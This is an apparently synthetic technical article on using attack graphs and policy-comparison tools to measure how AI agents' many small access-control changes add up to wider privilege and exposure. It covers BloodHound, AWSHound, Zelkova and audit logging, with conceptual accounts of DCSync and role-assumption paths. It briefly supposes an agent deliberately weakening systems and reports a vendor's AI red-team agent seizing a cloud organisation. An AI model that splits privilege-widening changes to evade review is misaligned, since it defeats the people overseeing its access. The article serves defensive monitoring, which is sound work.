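# Using attack graphs to measure how AI agents' configuration changes add up to wider privilege and exposure

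## What configuration diffs and attack graphs show

Access control rules determine who can do what on which computer systems. In a large organisation, these rules are stored in several places and edited every working day, for example when a new employee needs a shared folder, a backup job needs to read a database, or a contractor leaves. AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, now make some of these edits. Most edits are small, and a reviewer can approve each one in a minute, but several together can open a route from an ordinary account to a system the organisation meant to protect. Security engineers build attack graphs to find such routes.

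### How administrators grant access and reviewers read the change

Most large companies keep their accounts in Active Directory, Microsoft's database of the users, computers and groups on a Windows network. Administrators grant one of these objects rights over another. Ngo (2026), in *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*, lists common ones: the right to reset a user's password, edit an object's attributes, add members to a group, or rewrite an object's security settings. The last two are riskier than they sound because whoever holds them can grant further rights. A right that belongs to a group belongs to every member, and groups can sit inside other groups, so adding a user to one group may give them rights that its member list doesn't show.

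Cloud platforms add roles, which are bundles of permissions that a person, a program or a machine takes on ("assumes") for a limited time. One policy sets what the role may do, another sets who may assume it, and a role may itself be allowed to assume another role. Network rules form a separate layer. A firewall rule permits connections from some addresses to others on particular ports. *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs* (Lippmann and Ingols, 2005) points out that firewalls can hold hundreds or thousands of these rules. To learn which machines can reach which, an analyst has to work through the configuration files of every device that filters traffic.

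Reviewers usually see a change to any of these as a line diff, which shows the lines removed and the lines added. Suppose the only added line lets a reporting server connect to a payroll database on one port. The reviewer checks that somebody asked for this and that the addresses and port are correct, then approves it. That review is sound, but the line's value to an intruder depends on who can already get into the reporting server, which the diff omits because it did not change. A semantic diff, which compares the requests that two versions of a policy allow regardless of wording, shows more about the policy but not who controls the server.

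SpecterOps' *State of Attack Path Management* (2025) describes an extreme case. SpecterOps develops BloodHound, the best-known tool for drawing attack graphs of Active Directory. In July 2024 Microsoft disclosed a flaw in ESXi, VMware's software for running many virtual machines on one server. ESXi servers joined to a Windows domain gave full administrative rights to any domain group named "ESX Admins", regardless of who created it or why. A diff would show the new group as a line or two with an unremarkable name. It would not show the administrative rights, which come from the default behaviour of another company's product. ESXi servers often host the domain controllers, the machines that run the directory itself, so creating the group could give an attacker control of the whole domain.

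### The graph, in two edges

An attack graph includes the unchanged part of the configuration, which a diff leaves out. Its nodes are principals and resources. A principal is anything that can hold permissions, such as a person's account, a computer, a group, a cloud role, or the identity under which an AI agent logs in. An edge from one node to another means that the first can control or gain access to the second. An attack path is a chain of edges from a starting principal to a target.

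*Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) gives a small example. Alice's account belongs to a project group, and the group has administrative rights on a test computer. The graph has one edge from the account to the group and another from the group to the computer, so whoever takes over Alice's account can take over the computer, although no single line of configuration names both. If an administrator removes Alice from the group, the first edge disappears and the path is broken. Analysts can therefore review a change to permissions or membership by adding or removing the corresponding edges and recomputing what the graph connects.

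The same example has a third edge, from Alice's desktop computer to her account. Alice logged in on that computer, and it keeps a credential that lets it act on her behalf. An intruder on the computer can use that credential too. No permission file records this edge, so even a perfect reader of diffs would miss it. A graph that includes logins can therefore grow because of where people sign in, even when no permission changes.

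The target set consists of the critical principals and resources that the organisation most wants to protect. BloodHound calls its default target set Tier Zero, and domain controllers typically belong to it. A snapshot is the attack graph that a tool builds from the configuration collected at one time. A baseline is the snapshot that an analyst compares later ones against. These meanings follow the usage of identity-security tools, and other literatures differ. *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of more than 180 attack graphs and trees that found over 90 definitions.

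### Two kinds of growth

Following the edges forward from one principal gives its privilege reach, the set of resources it can reach directly or through attack paths. Following them backward from the target set gives exposure, the share of chosen starting principals that have at least one attack path to that set. SpecterOps' *BloodHound Glossary* has a close equivalent for each. "Impact" is the number of principals that someone could compromise through an attack path, and "exposure" is the number or percentage of principals in the environment that can reach a privileged asset.

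Exposure is usually wider than a list of direct permissions suggests. SpecterOps' *Getting Started with BHE* (2025), a guide to the commercial edition of BloodHound, includes a toy diagram in which the tool reports four direct grants of full control over Domain Admins, the most powerful group in a Windows domain. Nine principals can reach the group, because others can take over the holders of those grants.

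An agent's privilege reach and the exposure of the target set can change independently, and an agent can increase either one. Suppose an agent adds its own account to a group that administers forty test servers. Its privilege reach grows by forty machines, but if none of them leads to a critical system, the exposure of the target set stays the same. Suppose instead that the agent gives the whole sales department administrative rights on a server where a domain administrator is logged in. The agent gains nothing for itself, but anyone who has or can steal a salesperson's account now has a path to control of the domain. A monitor that tracks only the agent's own permissions would report the first change and miss the second, which is far worse.

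The length of a diff is a poor guide to either quantity because the effect of an added line depends on the rest of the graph. When a line adds an edge from node *u* to node *v*, every principal that could already reach *u* can now reach everything that *v* could already reach. If *A* nodes lead to *u* (counting *u* itself) and *v* leads to *D* nodes (counting *v* itself), the new edge connects up to *A* × *D* pairs that had no connection before. With 300 accounts upstream and 50 servers downstream, one added line connects up to 15,000 new pairs, while the same line between two isolated nodes connects one. A reviewer cannot determine *A* or *D* from the added line alone.

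### From hand-drawn graphs to BloodHound

Attack graphs were first drawn by hand. Jha, Sheyner and Wing, in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, describe "red teams", specialists whom organisations hire to attack their systems, mapping all the paths by which an intruder could succeed. *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* puts the practical limit of hand construction at about a hundred nodes and instead uses a model checker, a program that searches every state a system can enter. This method was thorough but very slow. One exercise with five computers and eight kinds of attack took two hours and produced a graph of 5,948 nodes.

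In 2002 Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, in *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis*, avoided the explosion by representing each attack step by its preconditions and results. Copying malicious files to a victim with an old Unix command, for instance, requires the command on the attacking machine, a foothold on that machine, a network connection to the victim, and a setting that makes the victim trust the attacking machine. The connection and the trust depend on configuration, and patching software removes neither. They also assumed that no step destroys what an earlier step gained, so the attacker never has to backtrack. An analyst then needs to record each fact only once, which shrinks the five-computer problem to at most 229 nodes. The assumption is not always true, but they argued that it rarely misleads. Even so, Lippmann and Ingols found three years later that no system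 had analysed a network of more than 20 computers, although enterprises needed to analyse networks of 10,000 to 100,000.

Dunagan and colleagues reached that scale by leaving out software flaws and including only logins, group memberships and administrative rights, which they collected from one large organisation over eight and a half days in March 2007. The graph had 351,919 nodes and about 4.5 million edges. In what they called an "identity snowball attack", an intruder compromises one machine, uses the credentials of whoever is logged in to take over more machines, and repeats this from each new machine. They sampled 1,000 machines at random, and an attack starting from any one of 981 of them could reach more than 1,000 others. They attributed this to "the aggregation of locally reasonable decisions" to grant privileges, in organisations without tools for seeing the combined effect.

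Heat-ray, their system, looked for small sets of edges whose removal would break up the graph. After ten rounds of proposals, the number of sampled machines that could start a large snowball fell from 981 to 41. Simpler rules, which judged each group or account by its own size instead of its place in the whole graph, found much worse repairs. One ranked each group by its number of members times the number of machines it administered, and removed the administrative rights of the highest-ranked groups. That left just over half of the sampled machines able to start a large snowball. A similar rule for accounts left more than three quarters, and both rules together left about 240 in 1,000. The results come from one organisation, and the researchers computed the improvement on the graph without reporting that anyone had made the changes. The experiment tested which old permissions to remove, but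 not whether a reviewer would have caught them when they were added.

BloodHound brought the idea to practitioners. Robbins and Vazarkar (2016), in *Six Degrees of Domain Admin*, presented it with Will Schroeder at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2016. In the SpecterOps podcast *10-Year BloodHound Anniversary Pt. 1* (2026), Schroeder recalls that the team spent days or weeks chaining together eight or ten steps by hand before they put the data into a graph database. The first version had three kinds of node and three kinds of edge. BloodHound now also covers Microsoft's cloud directory, and in July 2025 SpecterOps (2025) opened it to other systems, such as the code-hosting site GitHub and the password manager 1Password. Other vendors sell analysers that link exposed entry points to valuable assets, including the one used for TrendAI's *2026 Cyber Risk Report* (2026).

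Verizon's annual study of data breaches first used the method in 2026. *The 2026 Verizon DBIR Stopped Asking How Attackers Get in* (Fruge, 2026) relays the study's main result, that exposure was about 80% in 16% of the organisations studied. Fruge works for XM Cyber, which sells attack-path analysis, but the figure is Verizon's. Many organisations would therefore measure an agent's changes against a baseline that is already poor.

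### What a reader of diffs can miss

Given a baseline snapshot and a later one taken after an agent has made a set of changes, a computer can use the graph to check whether any principal's privilege reach or the target set's exposure has grown. If either has, it can also find the responsible sets, which are the smallest groups of changes that opened the new paths. Leaving out any one change from a responsible set would have kept its path closed. How reliable these answers are depends on how complete the graph is.

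A competent reviewer who reads every line diff could still miss that the changes add up to wider privilege. A diff may display every changed line without showing what the changes jointly permit, either because the reader would have to combine them with thousands of unchanged lines or because a necessary fact, such as a login, is in no diff at all. How often reviewers miss these paths has to be measured. SpecterOps says access reviews often overlook them, and reports finding environments in which every ordinary domain user was an administrator of every workstation, sometimes for years, without anyone noticing. These claims are believable, but they come from consultants who also sell the remedy, and they don't include a count of the paths that reviewers did catch.

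Agents make the question pressing because they can make many changes across different systems. Suppose that an agent makes 200 changes in a month. A reviewer who reads them one at a time makes 200 judgements, but the changes form 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million triples, any of which might complete an attack path. Different teams might also approve the changes. The directory team might approve a group membership one week, the cloud team a role two weeks later, and the network team a firewall rule after that, with nobody responsible for considering the three together. Checks of the combined changes are often infrequent, too. In a survey of more than 500 security leaders for SpecterOps' *2026 Trends in Identity Attack Path Management* (2026), only 39% said that their organisations evaluate attack paths continuously.

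Existing access practices add to the risk. O'Reilly cites a January 2026 survey by the security company CyberArk in which 91% of 500 US practitioners said that at least half of their privileged access is always on. Deploying an agent can also create permissions automatically. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, examined a toolkit for launching agents on Amazon's cloud that generates default roles with a single command. It showed how the permissions in those roles combine to allow a full attack.

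The closest thing to a live demonstration is a vendor's test. Lagonsin (2026), in *Skyhawk AI Red Team seizes AWS organisation in seconds*, reports that Skyhawk Security's attacking agent started with a low-privilege role and gained control of a financial company's entire Amazon cloud organisation. According to Skyhawk, the agent used no software flaw or unusually broad permission, and the company had deliberately set every role and permission along the route. A reviewer checking each setting individually would have found them all valid.

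None of these measurements depends on why a change happened. Ngo attributes the usual decay of Active Directory to operational pressure, forgotten legacy permissions, staff with overlapping duties and administrators who sign in where they should not. An agent trying to weaken the system could add the same edges and produce an identical graph. An analyst can therefore measure the damage and close the path without first determining whether the agent acted by mistake or on purpose. For the same reason, a new path is weak evidence of bad intent, especially since a person may have added all but its last edge years before the agent arrived.

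## Check what access each policy change adds

Reviewers can use a semantic diff to compare what the old and new versions of a policy allow, instead of relying on the text of the change. This is the strongest form of change-by-change review, so it is the baseline an attack graph has to outperform, rather than a tired person reading added and deleted lines.

### How the text of a change misleads

*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, Amazon Web Services, 2018) uses a university course to show how Amazon's policy language works. A policy is a list of statements, each of which allows or denies certain principals certain actions on certain resources, sometimes under conditions. A request succeeds if at least one statement allows it and none denies it, regardless of the statements' order. In the example, one statement allows everybody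 to read every file in the course folder, and another denies students access to the answer file.

Suppose an agent deletes the second statement. The line diff shows only a deletion, as it usually does when access is tightened, but students can now read the exam answers. Suppose instead that the agent adds a statement allowing teaching assistants to read the exam. The diff shows a new grant, but nobody gains access, because the statement about everybody already covers it. A reviewer who treats added lines as grants and deleted lines as restrictions would misjudge both changes.

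Exceptions inside a denial are even harder to check. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) describes a musician whose policy both allows and denies everything, so nobody can read any file. The musician then edits the denial to cover everything except certain songs and lyrics. The new lines list those files under "Deny", but the change opens those files, and only those files, to the public. *SkyEye* (2025), a study of AWS permissions, warns that ordinary diffs can fail to show such subtleties.

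Wildcards make it hard to see how many permissions a role grants. In Azure, Microsoft's cloud, an asterisk in a role stands for every action whose name fits the pattern, and there were 15,481 administrative actions when Parisel (2025) downloaded the list for *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach*. Customers who write their own roles may put the asterisk in the middle of a name. Parisel searched for the widest pattern that a badly placed asterisk could make from each action, leaving out obvious ones such as a bare asterisk. For about half of the actions, that pattern matched actions from more than one resource provider, the separate services into which Azure sorts its actions. These are worst cases from a search program, and Parisel did not count how often they occur in real roles. Even well-written roles can gain permissions unnoticed. When Microsoft adds an action whose name fits an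 existing pattern, everyone whose role contains that pattern gains a permission, and no diff records it because nobody edited the role.

Vatsa and colleagues tested how well people understand access policies. They gave 41 graduate students and software engineers with moderate experience of AWS two versions of a policy that differed in wording but allowed exactly the same requests. Only 18 of the 41 saw that the new version added no access, and only 16 saw that it removed none. With a summary of what each version allowed, 39 and 38 answered correctly, respectively. The mistakes in this task were false alarms, so the results do not show how often people overlook a real grant. Closer evidence comes from another task, in which participants read a single policy where one broad statement, placed among several restrictive ones, opened every storage bucket. Sixteen of the 41 failed to describe its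 full scope from the text, and nobody failed with the summary. Everyone worked from the text first and saw the summary afterwards, so the results somewhat overstate the summary's benefit, though the researchers estimate that practice explains only part of the gain.

Asking a language model to read the policy text may not be a reliable check. Vatsa and colleagues asked several models to predict whether a policy would allow or deny 20 requests, half of which it allowed. The reasoning models were right 59% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, even though their written explanations of the same policies were fluent and consistent. The best of them, Grok 3, is now well behind the leading models, and newer ones may do much better. A calculation that covers every possible request doesn't depend on how well a model predicts.

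### Margrave lists every decision that changed

In some policy languages, an edit can also change access by changing which rule takes precedence. XACML, an industry standard for writing access policies, lets the policy writer choose how to settle conflicts between rules. Under one setting a denial always overrides a permission, under another a permission always overrides a denial, and under a third the first rule that applies decides. With the third setting, moving a rule up the file can change who gets access even if the text of every rule stays the same. Switching to a different setting takes an edit of only a word or two, and it can reverse the outcome of every request on which two rules disagree.

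*Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) describes a tool called Margrave. Margrave turns each value that a policy mentions, such as the role "Faculty" or the action "Assign", into a yes-or-no question, and represents the whole policy as a decision diagram. A request starts at the top, follows one branch at each question, and ends at "permit", "deny" or "not applicable", which means that no rule covers the request. The questions always come in the same order. Margrave stores identical parts of the diagram only once and drops any question whose answer makes no difference. This keeps the diagram smaller, which matters because each extra question doubles the number of possible requests.

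Margrave compares two versions of a policy by following their diagrams together and labeling each endpoint with a pair of outcomes, such as "not applicable before, permit now". An analyst can then ask for every request that went from one outcome to another. Margrave doesn't treat any kind of change as worse than another, because an administrator who wants to publish something will worry about new denials.

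The Margrave paper's main example is a university's grading policy. Faculty may assign and view both internal and external grades, and students may receive external ones. Somebody then adds teaching assistants and carelessly gives them the same rights as faculty. Margrave compares the two versions and lists eight kinds of request that the new policy permits and no rule covered before. These are the combinations of two kinds of person (an assistant who is also a student and one who is not), two kinds of grade, and two actions (assigning and viewing). Four of the eight involve external grades, which assistants were never supposed to assign or view. In a corrected version, every change involves only assistants and internal grades.

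The list doesn't identify which grants are mistakes. Someone has to notice that external grades shouldn't be on it, and Fisler and colleagues assume a "vigilant user" who will. They did not test the tool on users, and they admit that its raw output, rows of ones and zeros, needed a better display. The comparison was fast, taking two milliseconds on a computer of the time for the policy of a working conference-management system. That policy had 50 yes-or-no questions, and so up to 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) combinations of answers.

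Early in the example, Margrave reported that a person could be both faculty and student, and so could both assign and receive grades. The researchers then added the assumption that no one holds both roles. Analysing the policy can't show whether this assumption is true, because the policy doesn't record who holds which role. If an administrator enrols a professor as a student, the assumption becomes false, but the policy and Margrave's result stay the same.

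### How AWS checks for new access

AWS's counterpart is Zelkova, which translates a policy into a logical formula. If the allowing statements are *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on, and the denying ones *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on, a policy allows exactly the requests that satisfy

(*A*₁ or *A*₂ or …) and not (*D*₁ or *D*₂ or …).

A change adds access if some request satisfies the new formula but not the old one. Zelkova uses solvers to look for such a request. Solvers are programs that either find values that make a formula true or prove that none exist. In the course policy, the old formula was "*A* and not *D*", where *A* covers anyone reading any course file and *D* covers students reading the answer file. Deleting the denial leaves just *A*. Any request that satisfies only the new formula must satisfy both *A* and *D*, so it is a student's request to read the answer file. The solver can find this without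 a list of students or files.

The same comparison exposes a worse fault in the course policy. Backes and colleagues compare it with a stricter policy that lets students read only the exam, and teaching assistants only the exam and its answers. The looser policy allows everything the stricter one does, but it also lets anyone read any other file in the folder, such as the class roster, because "everybody" includes people outside the university. Some AWS customers had written their own scripts to search policies for dangerous patterns like this one, but a script that matches text cannot account for how statements interact. Wildcards make comparing policies logically very hard in the worst case, but Zelkova took at most 160 milliseconds on 99% of a random sample of one million questions.

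AWS sells this comparison to customers as CheckNoNewAccess. According to AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess*, the check takes the existing policy, the new policy and the policy type, and returns "pass" or "fail". The type can be an identity policy, which sets what a principal may do, or a resource policy, which sets who may use a resource. Resource policies include the trust policies that control who may assume a role. AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* gives an example in which the existing policy lets people start and stop only the virtual machines labelled with their own name. The new version omits that condition, so the check fails. Customers can run the check automatically on each proposed change before deploying it, and AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* explains how to run it while editing a policy by hand. Huawei Cloud's *Checking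 Whether a Policy Has New Access* describes a similar service that also takes two policy documents.

AWS's *Checks for validating policies* explains that the check fails when Zelkova cannot determine whether a statement grants new access. A pass is therefore strong evidence that the new policy allows nothing the old one did not. The new policy usually does grant new access when the check fails, though in rare cases it only might. The response identifies only one offending statement at a time, so a developer has to fix it and run the check again to find the next.

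Administrators often have to grant access that somebody needs, and every such grant fails the check. If 120 of an agent's 200 changes in a month are legitimate grants, a reviewer gets at least 120 failures and still has to judge each one. To reduce that number, AWS suggests comparing each new version with a fixed reference policy instead of the previous version. The reference policy sets an upper limit on access, and a change that stays within the limit passes. AWS's example forbids passing certain sensitive roles to other services, which is a known way to gain higher privilege. A fixed reference also helps when an agent widens a policy in ten small steps. A reviewer who approves each version by comparing it with the one before never sees the total change, but comparing the tenth version with the reference shows it for that one policy.

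### Where the check stops

The main limit is that the analysis, according to AWS, "only considers information contained within the input policies". It cannot determine, for instance, whether an account belongs to the customer's organisation, because neither policy includes that information.

*Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how two policies interact. A role called Ace in account 111 needs to read files in a storage bucket that belongs to account 222. The bucket's policy can grant access to account 111 as a whole, and Ace's policy can grant Ace access to the bucket. Ace can read the files when both grants are in place, but not with only one of them.

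Suppose an agent adds the bucket's grant on Monday and Ace's on Thursday. CheckNoNewAccess would correctly fail both changes, since each policy now allows something it did not allow before. But Thursday's result would be the same if Monday's grant had never existed. A reviewer who saw both failures would know that two policies had become wider, but would still have to work out that Ace could now read the files. Analysing each policy separately for Ace's request and requiring both to allow it is not enough either. The bucket's policy names the account and not Ace, so by itself it appears to give Ace nothing.

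Barnett and colleagues at AWS built a second tool to solve this. It follows how permission passes from an account to the roles inside it, and calls Zelkova separately for each. In about 1,500 test cases, its answers all matched the decisions of the software that handles AWS requests, and half of them took less than 182 milliseconds. Amazon uses the tool to list every principal that can reach especially sensitive data, and to test proposed changes to organisation-wide policies before applying them. When the paper appeared, the tool was an internal service, and AWS was working on versions for customers.

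This review is much stronger than comparing two documents. Given all the relevant policies, it would show that Thursday's change gave Ace access. It determines whether a particular principal may make a particular request. Suppose a contractor administers the machine that runs Ace's programs. The contractor can then act as Ace and read the same files, although no policy on the bucket or on Ace mentions contractors. An attack graph would show this as a path from the contractor through the machine and Ace to the files.

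Other changes can add access without editing a policy document, so CheckNoNewAccess misses them. For example, AWS customers can attach an identity policy to a group of users. Adding a member to the group leaves the policy document unchanged, so the check would compare two identical documents and pass. Likewise, no policy document changes when the professor enrols as a student or when a domain administrator logs in to a poorly protected server.

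The check also doesn't cover network routes. A policy might allow a server to read a database when no network route connects them. If someone later opened a route, the server could read the database without any change to the policy. Backes's *Reachability Analysis for AWS Based Networks* describes Tiros, a separate AWS tool that encodes network configuration in logic and checks it against a customer's requirements. Tiros analyzes which machines can connect, and Zelkova analyzes which requests a policy allows, so finding this kind of access requires combining their results.

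The check will therefore rarely miss a new grant in a policy document, but it does not show what further access the grant makes possible or cover changes made outside policy documents.

### Properties meant to survive later changes

A defender of change-by-change review might reply that an organisation could prove once that its policy has some vital property, in a way that no later change can invalidate. Nobody would then need to recompute anything when an agent adds a rule. *Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies* (Gheorghiu, 2026) develops a theory of this kind.

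Gheorghiu treats a policy as a set of logical rules and facts from which a computer derives decisions. An extension of a policy keeps all its rules and may add more. A property is robust if the policy's rules guarantee it in every possible extension. Suppose a conference will appoint Alice, Bob or Carol as its chair. An administrator can prove that the chair will be unable to review a certain paper by showing that none of the three could review it as chair. If Dave later becomes a candidate, the administrator has to check only Dave. Although a policy has infinitely many extensions, Gheorghiu proves that checking whether a property is robust reduces to an ordinary search for a proof within the original policy.

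In this method, facts such as "Alice is on the programme committee" are part of the policy, so it can cover new group memberships, which CheckNoNewAccess cannot. In principle, somebody could also write logins and network routes as facts, which would answer part of the objection about missing documents.

However, the guarantee depends on Gheorghiu's assumption that people only add rules and never withdraw them, and administrators withdraw rules all the time. The theory doesn't cover deleting a denial, which is the change that let students read the exam answers.

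Prohibitions also have an unusual meaning in it. Normally "an author may not review their own paper" is true as long as no rule permits the review, and anyone who can edit the policy could add such a rule. Gheorghiu needs prohibitions that survive later edits, and so defines a prohibition by what would follow from breaking it. If an extension of the policy ever permits the review, every other statement becomes derivable too, a state that the paper calls "policy corruption". An agent can still add the forbidden rule. The proof ensures that the resulting policy is logically incoherent, but another mechanism has to detect the incoherence and reject the change. A real authorisation system without such a mechanism would grant the request.

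Under the paper's definitions, if a policy guarantees two properties in every extension, then every extension has both. The method therefore cannot catch safeguards that each hold separately but fail in combination, though the paper also suggests that it would. Such failures are the problem that a series of small changes creates. An override rule added later could not break the combination without contradicting the theorem that makes the properties robust.

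Gheorghiu presents the method as a complement to tools like Margrave and Zelkova, for policies still under development, and leaves a prototype to future work. AWS's reference policies offer a weaker guarantee that is available now. The comparison runs again at each change, so it catches when deleting a denial takes the policy past the limit, but only in the document it compares.

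## Collect the changes and build comparable snapshots

An attack graph can show that a path opened between two dates, but not which change opened it or who made the change. To find out, an analyst needs a log of the changes as well as snapshots from before and after them. The analyst can't explain a path if the change that opened it is missing from the log. If the analyst builds the two snapshots differently, the comparison will also show new paths that didn't come from any change.

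### Record each change and who made it

A useful record gives the time of the change, the object changed, its old and new values, and the identity that made the change. The analyst needs the old value to undo the change on a copy of the graph and check whether the attack path disappears. Audit logs often hold only the request, so the entry for a rewritten policy contains the new text, and the old text is lost unless somebody kept a copy.

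The analysis needs both the snapshots and the log. If an agent adds an account to an administrators' group at 10 a.m. and removes it at 4 p.m., the snapshots from the midnights before and after will match, although the attack path was open for six hours. The log alone can also miss a path, because a login can complete one without changing any setting.

The identity is the hardest part to record. Agents often work through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a program that offers them tools in a standard format. AWS runs one that lets an agent call more than 15,000 AWS operations with a developer's existing credentials, so a policy rewritten by the agent could look like one rewritten by the developer. To distinguish them, AWS adds two labels to each request, one showing that it came through an MCP server and one naming the server. Customers can use these labels in their policies, for example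 to let an agent read stored files but not delete them.

CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, also helps with tracing. AWS says that it records which client program signed in, and that later calls carry an identifier for that sign-in session. AWS adds the agent labels automatically on the MCP servers it runs, but customers who run their own need another way to mark the agent's calls.

Logs lose more detail about who made a change when agents share a service account. Teleport, which sells access-control software, describes agents whose requests all run under one AWS role, so the log records the role but not the person behind each request. If three agents share a role and make 200 changes in a month, the log shows 200 changes by one principal. The analyst can still measure the growth in exposure and find the changes that caused it, since neither calculation uses the name. But the analyst can't tell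 which agent to correct, and removing the role's permissions stops all three. The agents also share one node in the graph, so the analyst can measure only their combined privilege reach.

A partial remedy is to give each agent its own session name. The sample event in AWS's *CloudTrail* shows the session name next to the role name. But the program that assumes the role usually chooses the session name, so the name doesn't prove who acted. Giving each agent a separate role is better, because it separates the agents in both the log and the graph.

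Microsoft's tools can also hide the origin of a change. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, an agent's maker can let it use their credentials. Shamir (2026), in *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise*, explains that anyone who invokes such an agent acts through its maker's account. The agent may also start an automated workflow that runs under another person's connection. The final system's log would show the owner of the last credential used, who may not have known about the request. To trace the change, the analyst also needs the agent platform's record of who invoked what.

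### How BloodHound turns permissions into paths

BloodHound gets its data from separate programs called collectors. SharpHound queries domain controllers and the Windows computers in the domain, AzureHound covers Microsoft's cloud, and OpenHound covers other platforms such as GitHub and Okta, a service that manages company logins. BloodHound loads the collected objects and draws an edge for each relationship the collectors found.

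Only some of these edges can be part of an attack path. SpecterOps' *Traversable Edges* gives the example of a service desk group with the right to reset Bob's password. Anyone in the group can set a new password, log in as Bob and use all his rights. An edge like this, which gives control of the node it leads to, is called "traversable", and BloodHound's path search follows only traversable edges.

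Some permissions are dangerous only in combination. Domain controllers synchronize their copies of the directory by requesting changes from one another, including changes to password data. An account with both the GetChanges and GetChangesAll permissions on the domain can make the same requests and copy any user's password data, including that of the most powerful administrators, in an attack called DCSync. SpecterOps' *GetChanges* and *GetChangesAll* each note that an attacker can't abuse that permission by itself.

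BloodHound deals with this in post-processing, after it has loaded the data. It finds accounts that hold both permissions and adds a traversable edge, also called DCSync, from each one to the domain. SpecterOps calls this a composite edge, meaning a derived edge that represents several underlying relationships.

An agent could create this edge over two months by giving a synchronisation program's account GetChanges in March and then, while fixing an error, GetChangesAll in May. Before the second grant, BloodHound finds no path through either permission. Afterwards, anyone who can take over the account has a path to the whole domain. The responsible set contains both grants if the baseline dates from February, but only the second if it dates from April. GetChanges is also half of another composite edge, which combines it with GetChangesInFilteredSet and lets an account read the local administrator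 passwords that Windows stores in the directory. A reviewer who approves GetChanges would have to remember both combinations and check for them at every later grant.

The analyst should take the snapshot after post-processing finishes, because a graph that contains the new permissions but not the composite edges derived from them will look safer than it is. According to SpecterOps, newly collected data triggers a full analysis, but BloodHound Enterprise can skip post-processing when a user has only changed which objects belong to a protected zone. The path search shows the DCSync edge without the two permissions beneath it. The analyst has to retrieve those permissions with a separate query and save them so that they can be matched against the log of changes.

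Even a finished graph mixes data of different ages. For the most critical systems, SpecterOps recommends collecting the directory's structure once a day, and logins and local group memberships every three to six hours. When somebody removes a group membership, the next collection deletes its edge. But according to SpecterOps' *Data retention*, a login edge stays until it expires, after three days by default, because it represents a pattern of use rather than a currently open session. An administrator who stops using an exposed server on Monday may therefore still appear to be at risk there on Wednesday.

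### How several cloud policies become one edge

In AWS, the permission behind a single edge may depend on half a dozen documents. The rules below come from SpecterOps' *AWSHound* (2026), which introduces a free collector that builds BloodHound graphs of AWS. Before drawing an edge, the collector checks whether the relevant policies together allow the action.

It starts with the principal. The principal's own policies and those of its groups can each grant a permission, and one grant is enough. A permissions boundary, an optional policy attached to the principal, then sets an upper limit on those grants. The organisation can set further limits for all its accounts, for a group of accounts, or for one account, and a permission has to fall within the limit at every level. An explicit denial at any point overrides the grants. In the notation used above for Zelkova, the principal's side allows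 a request that satisfies

(*I*₁ or *I*₂ or …) and *B* and *O*₁ and *O*₂ and … and not *D*

where each *I* is a grant in the principal's own or group policies, *B* is the boundary, each *O* is the limit at one level of the organisation, and *D* covers all the denials. Only the *I* terms can grant anything.

Some resources also have their own policy, and how it combines with the principal's policies depends on the service. For storage buckets and Lambda functions (small programs that AWS runs on demand), a grant from either is enough if the principal and the resource are in the same account. If they are in different accounts, both must allow the request, as with the role Ace. Virtual machines have no resource policy, so only the principal's policies matter. Encryption keys have their own procedure, which starts with the key's policy.

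A change to a permissions boundary can open a path even though the boundary itself grants nothing. SpecterOps describes a deployment role whose policy lets it create Lambda functions and assign roles to them. On its own, that policy would let the role create a function that runs arbitrary code as an administrator. The role's boundary allows creating functions but omits the permission to assign roles, so AWSHound draws no edge for assigning them. If an agent later adds that permission to the boundary, the edge appears in the next snapshot. The dangerous grant is in the role's policy, which the agent didn't edit, and may have been there for years.

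When a role's trust policy names a principal, AWSHound draws an edge called AWS_Trusts. The path search ignores this edge because the principal usually also needs its own permission to assume the role. If the principal has that permission, AWSHound draws a second edge, AWS_CanAssumeRole, which the search follows. The search follows only 36 of the tool's 156 kinds of edge. A trust policy may also name a whole account. SpecterOps' *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (2026) warns that this can amount to trusting every principal in the account, including any created later. An agent that creates a user there with permission to assume roles could therefore open a path without changing the trust policy.

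AWSHound has composite edges too. If a principal can create a role, attach policies to it and assume it, the principal can give itself administrator access and take over the account. AWSHound combines these three permissions into one edge from the principal to the account, and records on the edge which policy granted each one. This makes it much easier to trace the edge back to particular changes.

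AWSHound can't evaluate every policy condition. A policy may allow a request only from certain addresses, or only if the person used a second login factor, and those facts aren't known until somebody makes the request. AWSHound keeps a grant unless it can show that the condition fails, and ignores a denial unless it can show that the condition holds, so the graph tends to overstate access. It can also miss changes that weaken restrictions. For example, if a denial applies only to requests from outside the office network, AWSHound already ignores it, so deleting it adds no edge. A semantic diff would catch that deletion, which is a good reason to keep running one alongside the graph.

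SpecterOps built a demonstration in which a user in a development account can only replace the code of functions labelled "dev". One of those functions runs under a role that can send commands to a build machine. Credentials on that machine lead to a staging account, then to production, and finally to the account that manages the whole organisation. Several of these steps have conditions that look sensible. Because SpecterOps planted the path, it illustrates the method but is not evidence of how common such paths are. The post's author does report having met every step in real work. The tool also works at scale, taking about 15 minutes to process a real organisation with more than 500 accounts into a graph of some 160,000 nodes and 10.5 million edges.

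### Add the network

AWSHound doesn't read firewall rules or routing tables. *Evaluating and Strengthening Enterprise Network Security Using Attack Graphs* (Lippmann, Ingols and colleagues, 2005) describes NetSPA, an earlier tool that uses firewall rules to work out which machines can connect to which. It imports the firewalls' configuration files and vulnerability scan results, and an administrator enters by hand how the parts of the network are connected.

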